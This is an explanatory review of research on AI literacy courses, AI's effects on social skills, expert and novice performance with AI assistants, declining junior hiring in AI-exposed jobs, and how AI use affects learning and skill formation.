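Courses in using AI are spreading faster than good evidence about them. The trials so far mostly show that people can learn a specific procedure. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), intelligence analysts became better at recognising AI-generated images after an expert taught them for 30 minutes, but the researchers tested them immediately afterwards. The signs of an AI-generated image also change as the software improves, so the lesson may go out of date even if the analysts remember it.

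*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a short workshop at a French middle school improved how pupils managed their use of a language model on science problems. The researchers observed what pupils did, which is better evidence than pupils' own accounts, but they had to compare existing classes at a single school.

Gains on a test of AI literacy may not extend to the behaviour a course is meant to change. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. They averaged 55.2 on an AI-literacy scale, against 51.4 in the control group, but did no better on the items about recognising AI persuasion and its influence, even though persuasion was one of the study's main concerns. In *Belief Updating and Delegation*, people with higher AI literacy didn't reliably make different choices about what to delegate.

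Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, gave 87 university educators an online course on AI's abilities and limits, writing prompts, and evaluating output, then examined the chatbots the educators built to see whether they used what they had learned. The educators adopted the parts of a good prompt for which the course supplied a template, but rarely used strategies that had no template. They told their bots what to do more often than what not to do. They tested ordinary uses, so their tests missed 74 percent of the hostile or manipulative uses that real users later tried, and they seldom improved their bots after testing.

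People again used a technique when something in front of them prompted them to, as the students with the radiation problem did when they had a hint. Still, the course had practical results, since 36 of the bots reached real users and colleagues adopted 63. A template also works even if nobody remembers the lesson.

Guidance on how to use AI during a task can greatly affect how much students learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of trials, describes one in which 95 undergraduates revised construction engineering. On a later test without AI, students who had used AI with a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 SD higher than those who had only lecture slides. Students who had used AI without the structure scored only 0.09 SD higher than the slides group. The structure helped while students had it, but the trial doesn't show that they would have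 used AI in the same way afterwards in a different subject.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, recommend that firms give employees short training in eliciting, filtering and checking AI output. In their experiment, 179 university students spent three days learning how language models work, some using only ChatGPT and others using anything except a language model. Students who had rated themselves good at using AI gained most from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge made no difference. But the experiment didn't test the recommended training. Some students did get a roadmap of topics to study, which made their results less uneven. Because the students were studying language models, experienced AI users may also have had a head start that they wouldn't have had in a subject like contract law.

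A short practical course seems worthwhile for someone who doesn't use AI. The case for years of lessons in directing AI is much weaker, because the tools change so fast and good instructions seem to depend on clear writing and subject knowledge, which schools already teach.

### When AI is good with people

Deming argued in 2017 that social skills gained value because computers couldn't do work that required them. AI systems now hold fluent conversations, and in some experiments they do better than people. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4, given basic personal information about its opponent, was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 percent of the debates that weren't tied. MIT Sloan describes negotiations between AI agents in which those instructed to be warm and empathetic generally did better than those instructed to be cold or ruthless, because their counterparts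 were less likely to walk away. Warmth is no longer scarce, since a user can get it from an AI with a one-sentence instruction.

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12 percent more likely to get a job offer and 17 percent more likely to still be in the job after 30 days. Of those given a choice, 78 percent picked the AI.

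AI may also make social skill less valuable between colleagues, because it can summarise a confusing meeting, translate a message or rewrite a rude one. In Deming's model with θ = 1, a pair of workers with social skills of 0.9 gains 17 percent from working together, and a pair with 0.7 gains 2 percent. If AI raised these skills to 0.95 and 0.85, the gains would rise to 22 and 12 percent, but the more skilled pair's advantage would shrink from 15 points to 10. Some people will also trade tasks with an AI system instead of a colleague.

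Supporters of social skills can reply that many people want a human to stay in charge. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 Americans about everyday and work tasks. Many were happy for AI to do much of a task but wanted a person to oversee it, approve the result or make the final decision. People who worried about losing personal fulfilment were less keen on automation. These are survey answers, though, and the Philippine applicants show that people may choose AI when they actually face the decision.

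Accountability may protect human work better than preference does. In the Philippine experiment, human recruiters still decided whom to hire. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, although the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. Firms that are held responsible for their AI systems have a reason to pay people to supervise those systems. Accountability may also be part of why patients and clients trust doctors and lawyers, who can lose their licences.

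This protects some jobs more than others. A hospital may always want a doctor to tell a family that a patient is dying, and the doctor's social skill matters a great deal in that conversation. But if an insurer needs a person only to approve letters that AI has written, one employee may be able to approve hundreds a day. She needs little social skill, but she does need to know enough about insurance to recognise a letter that misstates the policy.

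## Expert knowledge and judgment

If most learning helps only with tasks similar to those people practise, the obvious alternative to general skills is to learn one field deeply. A student who spends ten years on pathology or insurance law doesn't need far transfer, because she will apply her knowledge to the kinds of problem she trained on. Much of the evidence on teaching supports this approach, including the trials of training for specific occupations. Subject knowledge also helps people direct AI, and expertise can earn higher pay if it is scarce.

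Much of what people learn by specializing carries over to their work. The risk is that a specialist depends on a single field keeping its value, and experiments with AI have produced conflicting results on whether the value of specialist skills is rising or falling.

### When AI helps beginners most

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied technical-support agents who received an assistant built on a GPT model that predated ChatGPT. According to *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), agents resolved 14 percent more issues an hour on average, and novices 34 percent more. The firm had trained the assistant on successful agents' conversations, so it passed some of their methods on to newcomers, who apparently learned from it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that during outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than before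 they had it.

Other early tools had a similar effect. The early-2023 version of ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by about 40 percent, and weaker writers gained most. In trials at three firms, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot raised the number of tasks developers completed by about 26 percent, with the largest gains among junior developers.

A much larger experiment suggests that AI can also make good workers worse. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 customer-service agents at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. For four weeks in January and February 2024, a random half had an assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen models. It suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, and agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestion. Access to the assistant raised customers' ratings by an average of only 0.04 points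 on a five-point scale, but the effect varied widely among agents.

| Agents, by earlier customer ratings | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating | Dissatisfied customers | Customers returning with the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 6% shorter | +0.81 | −21.5 points | No clear change |
| Second | 10% shorter | +0.19 | −5.1 points | No clear change |
| Middle | 11% shorter | +0.08 | −2.1 points | No clear change |
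| Fourth | 7% shorter | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | 4% shorter | −0.28 | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |

The best agents used the assistant least, in 18 percent of chats compared with 39 percent for the weakest. They were no less selective about its suggestions. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the best agents' work. Agents handle several chats at once, and the best ones began spending longer in other chats before returning to a customer. They also replied more slowly in the later stages, and more customers came back within ten minutes.

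The sizes of these effects are doubtful. Agents who rank in the top group after four weeks of ratings are there partly by luck, so their ratings should fall a little even without AI. Comparing them with top agents who lacked the assistant should correct for this. But the average rating of top agents with the assistant fell by 0.16 points, from 4.01 to 3.85. If the assistant lowered ratings by 0.28 points, the ratings of top agents without it must have risen by about 0.12, when they should have fallen. Different weighting might explain the discrepancy. The slower replies are better evidence of harm, though some of those results are only weakly significant.

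Even the "best" agents had less than a year's experience, and the average was about four months, so the experiment is evidence about talented beginners rather than experts.

### When the user has to know what to accept

*Verified, not generated* (2026) proposes an explanation for why results differ. AI narrows performance gaps between users when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when its output is reliably good. It widens them, or does harm, when users have to decide what to accept. For example, when Kenyan entrepreneurs received open-ended business advice from an AI system, their results depended on which advice they followed. Consultants using GPT-4 in 2023 performed more equally on tasks the model could do. On a task beyond its abilities, those who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't.

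Experienced people don't automatically benefit from AI either. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with developers who knew their software projects well. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that they believed the AI code editor Cursor had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Much of what they knew about the projects was tacit, meaning that nobody had written it down. A separate study of 19 developers found that the main barrier to using agents well was the agents' lack of such knowledge. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that developers in that study who handed over a whole task did worse than those who split it into parts.

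Better models haven't removed the difficulty everywhere. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an industry trial published in October, found that an agent did not help robotics developers finish more tasks, finish faster or produce solutions that worked better. The developers had little experience with agents, and by the second day of testing they had closed some of the gap in code quality.

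Ma, Koedinger and colleagues' *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) is the clearest comparison of experts and novices using an agent. Twenty designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists had 30 minutes to predict which employees would leave, a data-science task that a technology company had used in hiring. All used Copilot's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to invent a substitute measure of leaving, which the agent did badly by default. For instance, it might count people who attend few meetings as leavers, then use meeting attendance to predict leaving. Such a model can be over 90 percent accurate on the substitute measure but useless for predicting who will quit.

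| Result | 8 experts | 12 novices |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a full working analysis with example results | 2 | 6 |
| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own analysis | 51% | 22% |
| Noticed that their model was circular | 2 | 0 |

Whether AI favoured the novices depends on whether the employer measures completion or understanding. Two designers handed in complete analyses but could explain nothing about how their models worked, while one data scientist understood everything but finished only an eighth of the task. Experts took time to gain their understanding, because they explored the data and questioned the agent's choices. Expertise did not help people who didn't use it. Three experts scored zero for understanding, including one who had delegated the work to several agents and run out of time before reviewing it. People who trusted AI more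 were more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

The study had 20 participants, so it can only suggest patterns. The company originally gave applicants several days, and experts might have both understood and finished the work in that time.

The table compares the main experiments. The costs of error are illustrations of what a mistake would mean in each kind of work.

| Work | AI | What the user needed to check | Typical cost of an error | Result |
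|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support | GPT-based assistant from before ChatGPT | A suggested reply modelled on good colleagues' work | An unhappy customer | Novices gained most |
| Shopping support | Qwen-based assistant, early 2024 | A suggested diagnosis and solution | A repeat contact | Weak performers gained and the best lost |
| Consulting | GPT-4, 2023 | An analysis that might be beyond the model | Bad advice to a client | Gaps narrowed on suitable tasks; errors rose on an unsuitable one |
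| Mature software | Cursor, early 2025 | Code that had to fit a large project | Faults that others must find and repair | Experts were slower |
| Predicting who will leave | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026 | A polished analysis with a hidden flaw | Money spent on a useless product | Novices finished more and experts understood more |

The pattern fits the explanation in *Verified, not generated*, but the experiments differ in too many ways to prove it. The newer tools also do far more of the work, so the user has more to check. Experienced developers seem aware of this. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 67 of 99 surveyed developers mentioned software quality, especially correctness, as something they valued when using agents.

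A data-science contest gives some idea of how much human experts still add. Twenty-nine teams had ten days in October 2025 to work on 17 problems from industries such as insurance and health care, and they could use any AI tools. Luo, Du and colleagues later gave the same problems to newer models working alone (*AgentDS Technical Report*, 2026). The best system, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7, would have come ninth, and GPT-5.5, with one attempt at each problem, would have come eleventh.

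Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential. The top teams beat the AI systems, but the organisers had designed the problems so that standard methods would do poorly, and the AI systems had ten minutes per problem. However, the median team scored only 0.16 out of 1, which could happen only if many teams skipped problems and got zero for them. So the contest doesn't show that AI had overtaken most data scientists, or that the best ones would keep their lead if the AI systems had ten days.

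### Two meanings of judgment

People who expect AI to do most expert work often say that people will still be needed for their judgment. They may mean recognising a wrong answer, as the two experts did when they noticed that their models were circular, or deciding what is worth doing. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use "judgment" to mean working out how much each possible outcome matters. A forecast can give a 30 percent chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

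The two abilities are often connected. Participants in Ma and colleagues' study also had to help the company decide whether to invest further in its prediction feature. Someone who saw that the data couldn't show who would leave had a good reason to advise against it, while a participant impressed by 90 percent accuracy would probably have recommended building it.

Recognising wrong answers becomes less valuable as AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an expert reviews 1,000 answers, catches 60 percent of the wrong ones, and rejects 5 percent of the right ones.

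| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | The review pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 0.75 times as much as a wrongly rejected answer |
| 2% | 12 | 49 | 4 times as much |
| 0.2% | 1.2 | 50 | 42 times as much |

These figures are invented, but they show why the cost of errors matters. At the lowest error rate, reviewing suggested product descriptions would waste money, but reviewing chemotherapy doses could still be worthwhile. To stay valuable as the AI improves, the expert would have to improve too, or identify which answers are most likely to be wrong and review only those.

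For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, strong players working with computers could beat computers alone. Chess programs have since become so good that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake.

In parts of mathematics, AI now solves problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof line by line if somebody writes it in a formal language, so mathematicians don't have to search an AI system's formal proof for errors. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, and mathematicians may want to understand why the result is true. Both tasks take expertise, but probably less than finding the proofs used to.

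Most professions have nothing like a proof checker. It may take years to learn whether a treatment or a bridge design was a good choice, so doctors and engineers may be useful reviewers for longer. The same delay makes it hard to tell whether they are right when they disagree with the AI, so a confident specialist could keep overruling a better system without anyone noticing.

Deciding what is worth doing is likely to remain a human task for longer, because it depends on what people want. A patient may prefer a shorter life with less pain, and no one could prove her wrong with better medical knowledge. But the patient makes that judgment, so a specialist won't necessarily earn anything from it. If AI can explain the options clearly, she may need less of the specialist's time to decide.

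Experts keep an advantage where judging what is worth doing requires knowing the field. A biologist may sense that one experiment would settle a dispute while another would only add a detail. In late 2026, AI was still bad at some work of this kind, such as designing new AI evaluations, but that weakness could disappear. Even then, somebody would have to choose which problems to fund, though a laboratory needs fewer people to choose its projects than to carry them out.

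### Fewer openings for beginners

Employers in the United States seem to be hiring fewer beginners in the jobs most exposed to AI, even though beginners gained most in several experiments. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers at a time. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

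Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and employment held steady or grew where they use it to assist their work.

Many other things changed after 2022, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures don't establish that AI caused the decline. They tested several rival explanations by comparing young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Before any adjustment, growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth.

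| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to them | Gap still 18 points |
| Remote work | Adjust for how common it is | Gap of 15 points |
| A slump in technology | Leave out technology firms or computer jobs | Little change |
| Problems specific to graduates | Adjust for each occupation's share of graduates | Gap of 9 points, borderline significant |
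| The end of a pandemic hiring boom | Compare with 2018–19 | 13 of the 30 points lost since mid-2020 reversed the boom; 17 went beyond it |

The adjustment for education is hard to interpret. Graduates may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic. But AI may be best at replacing what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The true figure could plausibly be at either end of the range, or outside it. Another study, by Lambert and Schindler, attributes more of the decline to remote work.

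Another reason for caution is that the payroll firm's clients are larger than average. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap among young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. They used online résumés and job ads from more than 280,000 US firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. In the latest version (May 2026), junior employment at adopters fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters of the start of 2023, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' junior job ads.

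This helps reconcile the employment figures with the experiments. When juniors become more productive, a firm needs fewer of them unless demand for its product grows enough or they take over work from seniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that senior tasks were moving to juniors.

They were also surprised by how early the decline began, because the AI of early 2023 could automate few whole jobs. Firms may have stopped hiring people for work they expected AI to do soon. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, some of the jobs could return.

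Evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations. The business school IESE (2025, updated October 2026) reports falling wages in the most exposed US industries, especially among junior employees.

Some of the payroll results support the idea that experience complements AI, but they don't establish it. Mid-career and senior employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice, and this held after adjusting for education. But firms usually find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to dismiss an experienced employee, so the number of senior workers would stay stable for a few years whether or not AI complemented their knowledge.

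### How people become experts when AI does the practice

Junior work also prepares people for senior roles, so a law firm that has AI read its contracts may lose the process that trains its future partners. Even juniors who keep their jobs may learn less if AI does the difficult parts.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in the autumn of 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. PsyPost describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions across about fifty classrooms. Some classes practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

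Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table also includes two results that Fan (2026) summarises in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. All comparisons are with people who had no AI.

| Learners | While using AI | Afterwards, without AI |
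|---|---|---|
| Turkish pupils with an ordinary chatbot | 48% better on practice problems | 17% worse on the exam |
| Turkish pupils with a hint-giving tutor | 127% better on practice problems | No detectable difference |
| Developers learning a new library | No significant time saved | 50% on a quiz, against 67% |
| 120 Brazilian undergraduates with unrestricted ChatGPT | Finished a presentation faster | 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
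| 1,222 people in several trials by Liu and colleagues | Better | About 0.42 SD worse |

The Turkish pupils' practice results were a poor guide to what they had learned. Judged by those results alone, both chatbots would have seemed very successful. Anthropic, the AI company that published the developers' results, points out that the gap was largest on debugging questions. Debugging is a form of recognising wrong answers, so the developers who used AI did worse on a skill they would need to supervise it. The developers took the quiz straight after the task, and InfoQ (2026) notes that the study did not track longer-term learning.

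Other trials found that AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes gave American college students access to an assistant. This raised the scores they later earned without AI by 0.27 SD, and most of the gain remained a week later. Students who asked the assistant to explain ideas gained most. In Liu and colleagues' trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Users in these studies chose how to use the AI, so those who wanted explanations may have been keener to learn. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers decided which classes got hints.

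People may practice less simply because AI is convenient. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied how much it cost people to ask AI for help with logic puzzles. Their rate of reward later rose by 1.95 among those without AI, 1.66 when help was expensive, and 1.32 when it was cheap. The difference between cheap help and no help was only weakly significant, but it is in the direction expected from the other trials.

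Stanford University's evidence review of AI in schools supports a distinction between learning with AI and having it produce the work. In the November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues count 52 studies with strong causal evidence, up from 20 in March. AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand new material, but several such tools did no better than ordinary materials. Most of the studies of students were in higher education rather than schools. None shows whether learning gains last long term or whether people who learn with AI become competent professionals.

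The call-centre agents who stayed faster during outages may have learned from the examples of good replies they saw while still dealing with customers themselves. AI can also give people feedback on their work instead of doing it for them. In a trial of 968 people that Fan describes, participants practised responding with empathy while AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 SD.

A firm might still find training unprofitable. Suppose a trainee does routine work worth $70,000 a year, earns $50,000, and takes up $20,000 of senior colleagues' time. The firm breaks even and may end up with an expert. If AI can do the same work for $10,000, the trainee's work is worth only that much, and the firm loses $60,000 a year. It may be reluctant to spend that on someone who could leave for a competitor as soon as she is useful. Every firm could then rely on hiring other firms' experts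 until there were not enough of them.

The lost practice matters less if nobody will need those experts, just as few people regret that accountants no longer practise long addition. But training a specialist can take ten or fifteen years, so firms and students have to decide now whether to begin, without knowing what AI will be able to do when the training ends.

### The risk of specialising

Someone who specialises could finish training just as AI masters the field. The more common risk may be that AI remains imperfect but makes the work easy enough for many other people to do. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) examines this possibility. With AI guidance, for instance, nurse practitioners might take on parts of diagnosis that used to require a physician.

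One study used language models to rate how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks requires, with and without an AI assistant, and put the ratings into a model of the labour market. In the model, AI raises productivity most in expert occupations, which pushes their wages up, but it also lets more people enter those occupations, which pushes wages down. People in upper-middle-wage occupations face the strongest new competition. Those in the highest-paid occupations face hardly any, because few people come close to qualifying even with AI.

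In the model, the productivity gains outweigh the extra competition, so wage inequality between occupations rises overall. The effect of easier entry arrives slowly, with about 80 percent of it appearing within nine years. These are predictions based on AI's ratings of tasks, not observed wages, and the model leaves out new tasks and changes in how firms organise jobs. Still, the result gives students a reason not to stop at moderate expertise, which newcomers with AI may match more easily than very deep expertise. However, few people who aim for the top of a field get there.

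How hard it is to change fields also affects the risk of specialising. A nurse can retrain for medicine much more easily than for law, even if both require similar levels of expertise. Suppose a specialist earns $80,000 if her field keeps its value and $45,000 if AI masters it, while a generalist earns $60,000 either way. Specialising then pays more on average if the chance of AI mastering the field is below 57 percent. If the specialist could instead earn $55,000 by moving to a neighbouring field, that threshold would rise to 80 percent.

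That invented example leaves out risks to both workers. AI could lower the generalist's pay, because general writing and analysis are among the things AI does best, and someone with no specialism may have little to offer that AI doesn't. The specialist's neighbouring field may not be safe either, since an advance that lets AI master tax law would probably also affect contract law. The best protection may therefore be a second skill that depends on different abilities, such as managing clients or working with physical equipment.

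A student can reduce the risk by choosing a field whose early years of training are useful in several occupations, and by putting off the narrowest choices. Learning a field deeply is still a bet on what AI won't be able to do, or what people won't let it do, a decade from now.
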